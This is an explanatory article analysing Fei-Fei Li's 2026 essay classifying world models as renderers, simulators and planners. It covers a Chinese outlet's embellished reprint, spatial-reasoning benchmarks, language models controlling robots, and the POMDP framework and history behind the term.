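# Fei-Fei Li's June 2026 essay on world models and spatial intelligence

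## The essay, its author and the TMTPost reprint

Fei-Fei Li's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) is an essay about world models, a loosely defined class of AI systems that learn how an environment looks, behaves or responds to action. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote it with the team at World Labs, a company she co-founded. She sorts world models by what they output. Renderers output images, simulators output a description of the world itself, and planners output actions. Li holds that simulators matter most of the three and get the least attention.

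The essay came out on 3 June 2026 on Li's Substack newsletter, on X and on the World Labs website. The Substack version carries only Li's name and opens with a line from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: "The world is everything that is the case." World Labs' *Research & Insights*, the index of company posts, credits the company's copy, *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), to the "World Labs team". In the text, Li writes as "the World Labs team and I". The essay follows up one from 10 November 2025, in which Li argued that language alone is not enough for AI.

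Two of the company's investors then republished parts of the essay. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the opening of Li's *Taxonomy* in its newsletter. That excerpt includes the problem Li describes but stops just before she defines the three categories. Radical Ventures, where Li is Scientific Partner, published another excerpt on its blog, with a short summary of the three categories at the start.

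On 4 June the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reprinted the whole essay in Chinese and English. In its headline, TMTPost called text-to-video generation "painted skin" and pointed readers to a trillion-scale opportunity, but neither phrase is Li's.

### Li and World Labs

Li is best known for ImageNet, a database of pictures sorted by what they show. Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*, a profile from the institute she helped to found, puts its size at 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Neural networks learn from examples, and ImageNet gave them far more than researchers had before. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*, credits the database with helping to make possible deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Li's nickname, "godmother of AI", comes from her work on ImageNet.

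She directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018 and became a founding co-director of the university's Human-Centered AI Institute, the "HAI" above. During a sabbatical in 2017 and 2018, she was a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at its cloud business. These dates come from *Dr. Fei-Fei Li, The Godmother of AI* (Ferriss, 2025), a podcast interview transcript.

Li, Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall founded World Labs in January 2024, according to Contrary Research's *World Labs*. The company works on what Li calls spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about, generate and act in three-dimensional space. Its first product, Marble, turns text, images, video or a rough 3D layout into a 3D scene that a user can move through, as World Labs' *About Us* describes it. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2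 billion in stock. The deal closed in November, and Li became executive vice president and chief scientist of AMD, reporting to its chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

When Li wrote the essay, she was running a start-up, World Labs, with a product on sale. She placed that product, Marble, in simulation, the category she ranks highest, calling it "our first move into this territory". a16z, one of her investors, had already drawn a similar distinction in *Investing in World Labs*, which explains why the firm backed the company. It called image and video models tremendously useful but said none could create a true 3D representation of a world to walk through and build upon. These interests don't make Li's ranking wrong, but they are a reason to check her argument for it rather than rely on her standing. She doesn't put all her company's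 work in the top category, however. She lists RTFM, a World Labs model that generates video in real time as the user moves around, among the renderers.

### Language models, text-to-video models and world models

A language model is trained to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The models behind chatbots work this way, and current ones also take images.

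A text-to-video model generates a video clip from a written description, such as "a drone flight over a city at dusk." The output is a sequence of frames made of pixels, so a viewer can watch the clip but can't query the file for a building's height or what stands behind it.

"World model" broadly means a model of how an environment looks, behaves or responds to action, but people disagree about what exactly counts as one. Journalists usually explain the term by contrast with language models. Oreskovic writes that world models learn from data such as video of the physical, three-dimensional world, while language models learn from text, and that the aim is AI that understands how objects move, such as how a ball bounces. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) draws a looser contrast, saying that world models work with something else "instead of or in addition to" language.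 This looser version is probably safer, since language models now take images and some systems combine the two.

Researchers also disagree about world models, and the title of a 2025 survey by Ding, Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding World or Predicting Future*, refers to one of these disagreements. Some see a world model as an internal representation of how the world works, while others see it as a tool for predicting what happens next. A system might predict well with little understanding of how the world works if it has seen enough similar cases.

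Li set out to clear up confusion over the term "world model", which people apply to different kinds of systems. Her examples are a video model that produces beautiful but physically impossible flames, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine (a program that calculates how objects move and collide) that simulates combustion faithfully.

### The argument in brief

Li starts from a diagram that textbooks on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, have used for decades. An agent's action changes the state of the world, meaning the full description of every object, position, velocity and property at that moment. The agent sees only an observation, which is a partial view of the state such as a camera image, and uses it to choose the next action. Li distinguishes three kinds of world model by which part of this loop they output. Renderers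 produce observations, simulators produce state, and planners produce actions. Renderers are the most mature commercially, but their makers optimise them for visual plausibility rather than physical accuracy. Planners are the youngest, and almost all robot demonstrations so far have taken place in tightly constrained laboratories. Li argues that simulation connects rendering and planning, because a model with the right geometry and physics can derive both what a scene looks like and what an action will do to it. She grants that simulation also has the hardest open problems, including a severe shortage of 3D data. She expects one unified world model to do all three jobs eventually, and says World Labs has set out to build it.

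### What TMTPost added

TMTPost had published a long and admiring interview with Li by Zhao (2025) in December 2025. Its reprint of her essay, *李飞飞万字长文刷屏*, went up at 15:15 on 4 June 2026 under the name of a contributor account, 硅谷Tech news ("Silicon Valley Tech news"). The reprint opens with a commentary in Chinese, addressed to tech and venture capital circles and arranged as three "signals" about where the opportunities lie. The essay follows in a Chinese translation and in English, "slightly edited" by TMTPost. A label at the foot of the page marks the content as AI-generated without specifying which part. Most of the changes described below are in the headline and the commentary, so readers could compare them with Li's own words on the same page.

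The headline translates roughly as "Fei-Fei Li's ten-thousand-character essay floods screens: viral text-to-video is only 'painted skin', and the real trillion-scale opportunity is here."

"Painted skin" translates *huapi* (画皮), the title of a ghost story by the Qing dynasty writer Pu Songling. A man takes in a beautiful young woman, then looks through a window and sees a demon painting the human skin it wears. The story is well known to Chinese readers, and the phrase stands for an attractive surface with something bad underneath. In the commentary, the contributor calls the renderer a visual magician who can only "paint skin", and calls the surface of its output highly deceptive. The English text has no equivalent phrase. Li comes closest when she writes that a renderer "produces what a viewer would see, not what is", and gives the example of a drone shot in which the buildings look flawless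 from above but fall apart when one tries to drive through the streets below. TMTPost added the allusion to the demon story to Li's own contrast between surface and structure. Li also writes of the same systems, "The technology is real, and the markets are real."

The painted-skin metaphor for renderers seems inconsistent with TMTPost's earlier coverage. In October 2025, TMTPost's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li Unveils Real-Time Generative 'World Model'* reported the launch of RTFM and called it a breakthrough. RTFM is a renderer by Li's definition, so the metaphor would apply to it too.

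In a related change that is easier to miss, the commentary opens by defining a "real" world model as a system that learns the statistical structure of space and time. Li uses that description for world models in general. She gives no test for separating real ones from fakes, and she begins her section on renderers by calling them "the first kind of world model". She includes video models in the category and describes what they are good for, but a reader of TMTPost's opening could easily conclude that she excludes them.

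The trillion comes from one sentence. Li writes that Omniverse, NVIDIA's platform for industrial simulation, targets "what the company estimates as more than a trillion dollars of addressable market", and she lists factories, warehouses, supply chains and digital twins, which are working virtual copies of physical things. The estimate is thus NVIDIA's, for the market of an NVIDIA product, and NVIDIA is among World Labs' investors. In TMTPost's commentary the words "what the company estimates" are gone and the market has grown. It now takes in self-driving tests, architectural visualisation, engineering and drug development. Those items come from Li's next sentence, a list of fields that "depend on something simulation-shaped", to which she attaches no figure. The headline then turns a vendor's estimate into *fengkou* (风口), investors' slang for a market with the wind behind it. Li did call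 the commercial prospects of simulation "enormous" in her own voice. She did not put a number on them. (A notice below the article adds that its content is not investment advice.)

Li calls "world model" "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". TMTPost's commentary has her calling it the most overused and most semantically overloaded term in AI, which drops "one of" and "important" and adds "overused". The Chinese translation further down restores the first two but replaces "overloaded" with "overused". Li's complaint was that the term carries several meanings at once, which a taxonomy can separate. "Overused" means instead that people say the term too often, and it makes the essay look like an attack on hype. Translation may be part of the trouble, because Chinese has no everyday word for this sense of "overloaded". ifeng's *李飞飞最新万字长文* (2026), a separate translation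 posted 28 minutes after TMTPost's, has "most misused" at the same spot.

TMTPost's commentary also makes Li's criticism of renderers harsher, and translation does not explain the change. Li writes "that ceiling matters" about renderers' preference for plausibility over accuracy, and ifeng's Chinese wording is almost the same. TMTPost warns readers to beware the renderer's "fatal limitation" and, a line later, calls it "extremely fatal". Where Li writes that renderers "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot", TMTPost tells readers that they absolutely must not use one for either. It presents all this as the essay's hidden message, which partly concedes that Li does not say it openly. The limitation is hardly fatal, because researchers can build on renderers despite it. Li reports later that several robotics laboratories have taken an already trained video renderer and built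 on it a model that predicts both what will happen and what a robot should do, though she considers the results conceptual so far.

TMTPost's contributor is more optimistic about robots than Li. Li says reliable robots are still a long way off in kitchens, warehouses and operating rooms, and calls the gap between demonstration and reliable work "vast". The contributor promises that general-purpose robots will work reliably in the same three places once planners achieve a breakthrough. Li also describes several problems with simulators: the sim-to-real gap (the difference between how things behave in a simulation and in reality), scarce 3D data, generated shapes that look correct but produce nonsensical physics, and the heavy computation needed to simulate solids, fluids and cloth together. The contributor mentions the sim-to-real gap only as a difficulty for robot demonstrations, and describes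 no problems with simulators. This omission probably misleads investors more than the contributor's other changes, because the article recommends simulators.

TMTPost billed the essay as a *wanzi changwen* (万字长文), a "long article of ten thousand characters". The English original is roughly 2,000 words, about ten minutes' reading. Chinese editors use the phrase loosely for any long article, and ifeng also used it in the headline of a complete translation of fewer than 8,000 characters. TMTPost gives the length of its page as 20,760 characters, but that page contains the commentary and the essay twice over.

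The popular summary reports two of Li's claims accurately. The first is that renderers favor visual plausibility over physical accuracy, which makes them unfit for engineering and for training robots. The second is that simulators are undervalued. Of the three kinds, she writes, the simulator "gets the least public attention, and is the most consequential". TMTPost's description of simulation as the bridge between images and action also repeats Li nearly word for word.

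## Li's case that language alone is not enough

Li's June essay opens under the heading "The World Is Not Made of Words". She grants in the World Labs text that language models have given machines a remarkable command of concepts and reasoning. But she argues that they learn the statistical structure of text, while geometry, physics and dynamics govern the physical world. Learning the structure of text does not teach a model how a garden looks from a spot where nobody has taken a photograph, or what an object does when someone pushes it. The whole taxonomy depends on this premise, but Li gives it only a paragraph because she had argued for it at length seven months earlier.

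### The November 2025 essay

In *From Words to Worlds*, which World Labs lists as a "manifesto piece", Li (2025) called language models "wordsmiths in the dark", fluent about a world they have no experience of. She argued that they lack spatial intelligence, which she illustrated mostly with everyday examples, such as a driver who parks by imagining the gap closing between bumper and kerb, and a half-asleep person who pours coffee without looking at the mug. She repeated the argument at a San Francisco conference in April 2026. The Cryptonomist's *Spatial Intelligence AI* (2026) describes her subject there as the "3D and 4D world", the fourth dimension being time.

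Li defines spatial intelligence as the ability to perceive, reason, generate and act, but a system can do some of these without the others. Most of the tests described below cover perceiving and reasoning, and only the robot tests cover acting.

In November, Li required a single world model to have three properties. It had to be generative, meaning that it could produce worlds whose appearance, geometry and physics stay consistent, so that a chair keeps its shape as the viewer walks round it. It had to be multimodal, taking whatever partial information was available (pictures, video, depth maps, written instructions, gestures) and filling in as complete a world as it could. And it had to be interactive, outputting the next state of the world when given an action. In June, Li uses the term more loosely. She counts a text-to-video model as a world model of the renderer kind even if the geometry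 of its buildings is inconsistent on a closer look, though such a model would have failed her November definition.

Li also doubts current models because they cut their input into tokens, small pieces arranged in one- or two-dimensional sequences, even when the input is a video of a three-dimensional room. She thinks this makes simple spatial tasks, such as counting the different chairs in a short clip, needlessly hard, and she suggests architectures that organise information in three or four dimensions instead.

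It is easy to run three claims together here: that text omits spatial information, that models trained mainly on text reason badly about space, and that AI therefore needs a different kind of model. They need separate evidence, since a reader could accept that text omits a lot and that models reason badly, and still think that more pictures and more training would fix the problem. (Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of language models, also wants a different kind of model, but not the kind Li wants.)

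### What text leaves out

Ordinary prose omits most of the geometry of any particular place. A novelist may put a sofa by the window without saying exactly how far it is from the door. A photograph shows much of this geometry at once, and a few photographs from different angles show most of it.

Text does carry a lot of general knowledge about space, though, including how big things usually are. In *ReVSI*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the size of objects in a video, but replaced every frame with a black image. Several models still scored surprisingly well, presumably because the name of an object is enough for a decent guess. Such a guess works for a normal fridge, but it won't help anyone decide whether an unusually sized one fits in the alcove.

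Text can also describe a shape exactly if somebody writes down the numbers, as engineers do in coordinate lists and design files. So Li's claim is true of most of what people have written, but not of text in general. The claim matters less now that language models can learn from more than text.

### How well current models reason about space

Li co-wrote *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the main tests, VSI-Bench. It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. A model watches a video and must work out, for example, how many cabinets the room contains, how far the keyboard is from the television, or which way to turn on the route from the door to the bed. The researchers mark multiple-choice answers right or wrong. They check each numerical estimate against ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%,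 and the score is the share of tolerances it meets. An estimate of 122 centimetres for a one-metre stool is 22% off, so it meets six of the ten and scores 0.6.

People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions. The best model of 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 33 points lower, and seven of the twelve open-source models did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues had Gemini explain 163 of its wrong answers and sorted the errors by hand. They attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning and the rest to failures of vision, language or logic. In one case, the camera panned right from the bed to the window, and the model concluded that someone coming from the door should turn right, when the correct turn was left. Models could place nearby objects relative to one another quite well but struggled to work out the layout of the whole room. Asking them to reason step by step in words didn't help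 on average, but asking them to map the room first improved their answers about distance.

By November 2025 Li was making a stronger claim. The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence* quotes her as writing that state-of-the-art multimodal models "rarely perform better than chance on estimating distance, orientation, and size". This is hard to reconcile with her own benchmark, where the leading model did much better than chance and came close to human performance on distances and room sizes. People were furthest ahead on questions about layout and the order in which objects appeared, where they scored between 94% and 100%. Her claim fits many of the weaker models of 2024 better than the best one.

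VSI-Bench also had faults that made some models look worse than they were. Zhang and colleagues found that many of its reference answers came from rough 3D scans, which missed objects visible in the videos and got sizes wrong. Many models receive only 16 to 64 frames of a video, so the object in question may not appear in them. The counting questions had a different flaw, because a model could get 62% of them right by always answering "2". The team relabelled 381 scenes by hand and rewrote the questions to match the frames that a model receives. Commercial models' scores held steady or improved on the new version, while open-source models' scores fell by up to 40%. VSI-Bench had understated how well the commercial models did on several tasks, including counting, which weakens Li's example of the chairs.

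*SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports that a small model with extra training in reconstructing 3D scenes scored 73.0 on the original VSI-Bench, not far below the human score of 79. That probably overstates how close such models are to people, because Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on spatial data improves models' scores much less on the corrected questions.

Even large commercial models still judge distance poorly. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes 500 questions about 20 scenes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the height questions correctly but only 27% of the distance questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available when Li wrote her November essay, scored slightly higher overall (74.2% against 71.8%) but only 33% on distance.

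The models have improved very quickly at other spatial tasks. The research group Epoch AI tracks how often they can spot a mistake in a photo of half-built IKEA furniture. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model scored 28% in November 2025, the month of Li's essay, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% in September 2026. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher (2026), who trained as an architect, tested 13 models on construction drawings. In the spring of 2026, the strongest drew like cartoonists. By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could, with skilled guidance, produce drawings good enough for a building permit, at least for simple buildings.

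One model has even matched the human score on a test of drawing floor plans. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan, repeating this for 50 apartments while keeping notes. Scores run from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. The best model scored 0.362 when the test came out in May 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 0.586, the same as the human score. The comparison is rough because people attempted only 12 of the apartments. The scoring also depends mostly on which rooms connect to which, so a plan and its mirror image get the same score, and a model can do well without working out the length of any wall.

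Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, scored 18 models separately on layout and physical size. They gave each model several photographs of a room, a tabletop or a street, with the objects of interest marked. The model had to output a 3D box for every object, with its position, size and orientation, in metres and in a single coordinate system. The "Structure" score depends on whether the model got right which objects are neighbours, what shape they form together, and their order from left to right, front to back and bottom to top. The "Metric" score depends on position, overlap with the true boxes, and scale. A model that makes everything twice its true size gets no credit for scale.

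GPT-6 Astra came first with 81.4% on Structure but 58.7% on Metric, and no other model passed 41.5% on Metric. Wu and colleagues also asked the models for a path across the floor that ended within a metre of a target without hitting anything. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 30.3% of the time, and the runners-up 21.7%. The 18 models don't include Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current scores may be higher. The figures still fit the other results. Current models can often work out roughly how a space fits together but are much worse at giving its measurements in metres, which a robot arm or a builder needs.

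### Whether AI needs a different kind of model

In an experiment that bears directly on Li's conclusion, Wu and colleagues then replaced the map each model had built with the true positions of the objects, and navigation success rose by between 55 and 70 percentage points. So the models could plan a route well enough once they had the correct positions, but they had trouble getting them from the pictures.

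Wu and colleagues find the models failing at about the same step as Yang and colleagues, who blamed spatial reasoning in 2024. The two groups seem to disagree because they define reasoning differently. Yang and colleagues count turning a series of views into one overall map as reasoning, while Wu and colleagues count it as perception.

The map experiment gives Li some support. An accurate description of where everything is, in a form that a program can use, is what she means by state, and she wants simulators to supply it. But the experiment doesn't show that this description has to come from a new kind of model. Wu and colleagues also gave models better information without changing their architecture. Fine-tuning an ordinary vision-language model on spatial data improved it on both spatial and general tests, and giving models the distance to each object as a hint raised Metric scores more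 than hints about how objects relate did.

A model's answers might also suffer because it has to give them in words. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) addresses this with SpatialGen-Bench, a set of spatial questions that some models answer in text and others by generating an image. People scored 87.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% in text, and OpenAI's image generator, GPT Image 2, scored 54.5% in images. These are different models, so the comparison is loose, but drawing the answer brought no obvious advantage. Specialised training didn't clearly help either. SpaceR and Spatial-MLLM, two research models trained for spatial tasks, scored 45.8% and 32.8%, well below the general-purpose GPT-5.4.

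### Language models in control of robots

The result that is hardest to reconcile with Li's argument came out five months after her June essay. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model worked through a coding agent, software that lets it write and run programs, and received a simple goal for each of ten tasks. The tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and delivering checkmate in one move on a chessboard.

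The model first practised each task five times, each time in a different scene. It could keep only the files it had written during practice, such as notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each attempt from a fresh copy of those files. Nobody retrained the model in between, so it had to store whatever it had learned about moving the robot as text and code.

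GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part to a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model tested walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing a package. The models did much worse at household chores. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no laundry attempt ended with even one item in the washing machine.

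Results like these depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly. They can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot, or when they have simple tools for orienting themselves. Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that frontier models could not control a humanoid without a trained controller. A good score may therefore be partly due to the software between the model and the motors.

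Li could fairly reply that simulated tasks differ from work in a real kitchen. The models failed the tasks that most resemble kitchen work, and a simulator never fully reproduces the friction, clutter or floppy fabric of a real home. But the models have now done fairly well on real hardware too. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with a good result after five tries. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's test with physical arms.

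The robotics infrastructure company XDOF runs a harder test on real machines, in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra still failed in more than half of its attempts, but XDOF expects models to saturate the test before long.

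Language models have also overtaken systems designed for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot policies across several benchmarks and puts two language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot-control architecture, though some of those dedicated systems also build on language models. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Li did not have these results in June, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In July, in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026), she was still discussing why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training from language models.

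Her other reply is that these systems are no longer language models in the sense she meant. They learn from images as well as text, and the robot's camera supplies more images. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, likewise says in a footnote that today's agents evolved from language models but now work with other kinds of input. On this reading, the systems' success supports Li's slogan that language alone is not enough. It also makes the slogan much easier to accept, since hardly anyone now builds a leading model on text alone. But it weakens her argument for a separate class of world models, because the systems that improved so fast in 2026 are general-purpose models that learned to take images as input.

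## The loop of action, state and observation behind the three categories

Whether AI needs a separate class of world models depends partly on what the term covers. Li explains this using the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting in a world it sees only in part. She leaves out the mathematics, but it is short and shows that two of her categories describe the world while the third describes the agent.

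### What a POMDP consists of

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the POMDP for AI researchers, drawing on earlier work in operations research. They begin with a simpler case, the Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state of the world. It has four parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
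- A, the set of actions the agent can take
- T(s′|s, a), the transition rule: the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s

To hide the state from the agent, they add a set of possible observations and an observation rule, O(o|s′), which is the probability of observing o once the world is in state s′. (In their version, this probability can also depend on the action.) Sutton and Barto build the POMDP the same way in *Partial Observability*, slides for the textbook that Li cites.

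"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the world got there. This is why Li insists that a state include every position and velocity. A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so it can't serve as a state.

An agent that sees only observations needs a memory. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If it reacted only to its latest view, it would have to do the same thing in every corridor of the same appearance. So the agent keeps a belief, b, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A correctly computed belief contains everything that the agent's past actions and observations can tell it about the present state. After each action and observation, the agent updates the belief:

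b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) Σ T(s′|s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over every state s the world might have been in before. It gives the probability that the world is now in s′, given only the old belief and the action. The agent then multiplies that probability by how likely its observation would be in s′. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides all the results by their total to make them add up to 1.

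### A cup on a table

Suppose a robot believes that a cup stands near the edge of a table with probability 0.3 and in the centre with probability 0.7. It pushes the cup. A push topples the cup onto the floor with probability 0.8 if it was near the edge and 0.05 if it was in the centre. Before the robot looks, the probability that the cup fell is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

The robot then checks the table with an unreliable camera. The camera fails to see a cup on the table with probability 0.9 if the cup fell (otherwise it mistakes something else for the cup) and 0.1 if it didn't fall (perhaps the robot's arm is in the way). The view comes back empty. There are two ways this could have happened:

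- The cup fell and the view is empty: 0.275 × 0.9 = 0.2475
- The cup is still on the table and the camera missed it: 0.725 × 0.1 = 0.0725

These add up to 0.32, so the probability that the cup fell is now 0.2475 / 0.32, or about 0.77. If the camera had shown a cup, the probability would have dropped to about 0.04.

The robot uses the reward to decide what to do. Suppose finding the cup earns 10 points, feeling around on the table loses 1, and searching the floor loses 4. Before the robot looked, the table was the better choice, with an expected 6.25 points against −1.25 for the floor. After the empty view, the floor is better, at about 3.7 points against 1.3. The robot could also look again. If the camera's errors are independent, a second empty view would raise the probability that the cup is on the floor to about 0.97. Kaelbling and colleagues treat looking like any other action, even though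 it doesn't move the cup, because almost every action changes the world a little and gives the agent some information.

### Where Li's three categories fit

In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory matches Li's categories to the terms of the POMDP, roughly as follows.

| Li's category | Output | Part of the POMDP | In the cup example |
|---|---|---|---|
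| Renderer | Observation | Observation rule O | What the camera shows if the cup fell |
| Simulator | State | Transition rule T | Whether the push topples the cup |
| Planner | Action | Policy, which is not one of the six parts | Whether to search the floor or look again |

The match is only approximate. The observation rule takes a state as input, but Li writes in the World Labs text that renderers have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. A video model usually starts from earlier frames, and sometimes an action, and predicts the next frames. In the example, that is closer to predicting the 0.32, the overall chance of an empty view after the push. To get this number right for the right reasons, a model must capture both how cups topple and how the camera errs. But it could also get the number right through two errors that cancel out, such as overestimating how often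 the cup topples and underestimating how often the camera misses it. Nobody could detect those errors from the frame alone, which helps explain why Li doesn't trust renderers with engineering.

Simulators raise a different problem, because two different jobs have state as their output. The transition rule turns a state and an action into the next state. Kaelbling and colleagues' agent also has a "state estimator", which works out from its observations what state the world is probably in. World Labs' Marble produces the geometry of a scene from a photograph or a description, which is closer to the estimator's job. A separate physics engine has to compute what happens when somebody pushes the cup. The Shanghai team likewise cautions against mistaking Marble's collision meshes, the surfaces a physics engine uses to detect where objects touch, for a complete learned model of physical dynamics.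 Li's definition can include Marble, since it requires a "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful" representation, and a scene where nothing moves can qualify on geometry alone.

The planner corresponds to the policy, the rule that picks an action given the agent's belief. A POMDP's definition doesn't include a policy, which is found by solving the POMDP. Li calls the planner "in many ways, the inverse of the renderer", because a renderer takes actions and produces observations while a planner does the reverse. However, running a renderer backwards would only reveal which action led to a given picture. A planner also needs a goal and has to compare actions that nobody has taken yet.

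Li's categories also leave out the belief. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), a paper about world models for mission-critical uses, objects that none of her three categories has a place for a model "knowing when it is wrong". In the example, a simulator that reported only "the cup is on the floor" would be right most of the time, but it would omit the 23% chance that the cup is still on the table. A simulator could output several possible states with probabilities, but Li doesn't ask for this.

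### The history of the term

Li traces the phrase "world model" to a 1943 proposal by the psychologist Kenneth Craik, and says researchers had brought it into neural network research by the late 1980s and early 1990s. She also says its original definition comes from the POMDP tradition. The older texts mostly support her account, though some details need correcting.

The idea appears in Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions", which would let it try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. But the chapter where he says this does not use the phrase "world model". His example of a model, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, was also very different from a renderer. It was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it counted as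 a model because its parts combined in the same way as the oscillations that make up a tide. Craik says explicitly that a model need not resemble the real thing pictorially.

The phrase "world model" was in use in AI by 1970, with a different meaning. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a program that planned the actions of a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. The program's "world model" was a list of logical statements about where the robot and the objects were. "Operators" such as pushing a box turned one world model into another by deleting some statements and adding others, and the program planned by searching for a sequence of operators that reached the goal. In Li's terms, this "world model" was the state, and the operators served as the transition rule.

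The modern meaning appears in three papers from the same conference in 1990. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, a design for agents that learn from both real and imagined experience. Its world model was meant to "mimic the one-step input-output behavior of the real world" by taking a state and an action and returning the next state and a reward. Sutton tested Dyna in a small maze. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent generally found the best path and followed it by its fourth trip, much sooner than an agent that learned by trial and error alone. Dyna kept the policy, the world model and a function that scored states as separate parts, each with its own learning process.

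Sutton's agent could always observe its position in the maze, so this was the fully observed case and not yet a POMDP. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* dealt with the harder case, in which the current input doesn't contain all the information the agent needs. One neural network, the model, learned to predict the agent's next inputs, including signals for pain and pleasure. A second network chose the actions, using the model to learn how to avoid pain. In one test, the system had to balance a pole on a cart without being given the speed of either. Before learning, the pole fell after about 25 time steps on average. After a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000. The best results came from replacing the learned model with the exact equations of the cart and pole, which Li could cite in favour of accurate simulators.

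In the third paper, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), Thrun, Möller and Linden used one network to propose a plan, then improved the plan by running it through a chain of copies of a learned world model. The plan was again separate from the model.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, brought the idea to video games. Their agent had a vision part that compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, a memory part that predicted the next list given the action, and a controller that chose the action. They called the first two parts the world model. For a car-racing game, the world model had about 4.8 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and the controller had 867. They kept the controller that small so that nearly all of the agent's knowledge would be in the world model, which was trained without the game's rewards. The full agent averaged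 906 points, enough to count as solving the game. When the controller could use only the vision part, the agent averaged 632 and wobbled off the track on sharp corners.

Their world model doesn't fit neatly into Li's scheme either. It compressed each frame into 32 numbers and could redraw the frame from them, as a renderer would. It also predicted what an action would lead to, as a simulator would, but its predictions were in the same compressed form, which an architect couldn't use to measure a room. Yann LeCun, who also wants models that predict in compressed form, would not see that as a defect.

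### Whether a planner is a world model

The main conceptual objection to Li's taxonomy is that it counts planners as world models. In all of the work described above from 1990 on, a world model predicts what follows an action, and a separate part of the agent picks the action. Li set out to sharpen an overloaded term, but she has added a meaning that it did not have in the tradition she cites.

The old division between transition rule and policy is useful in practice. How a cup behaves when pushed doesn't depend on the robot's goal, so the robot can use the same transition rule whether its job is to keep the cup upright or to knock it off the table, though it needs a different policy for each job. Researchers who keep the two apart can give an agent a new goal without making it relearn the physics, and can find out which part caused a failure.

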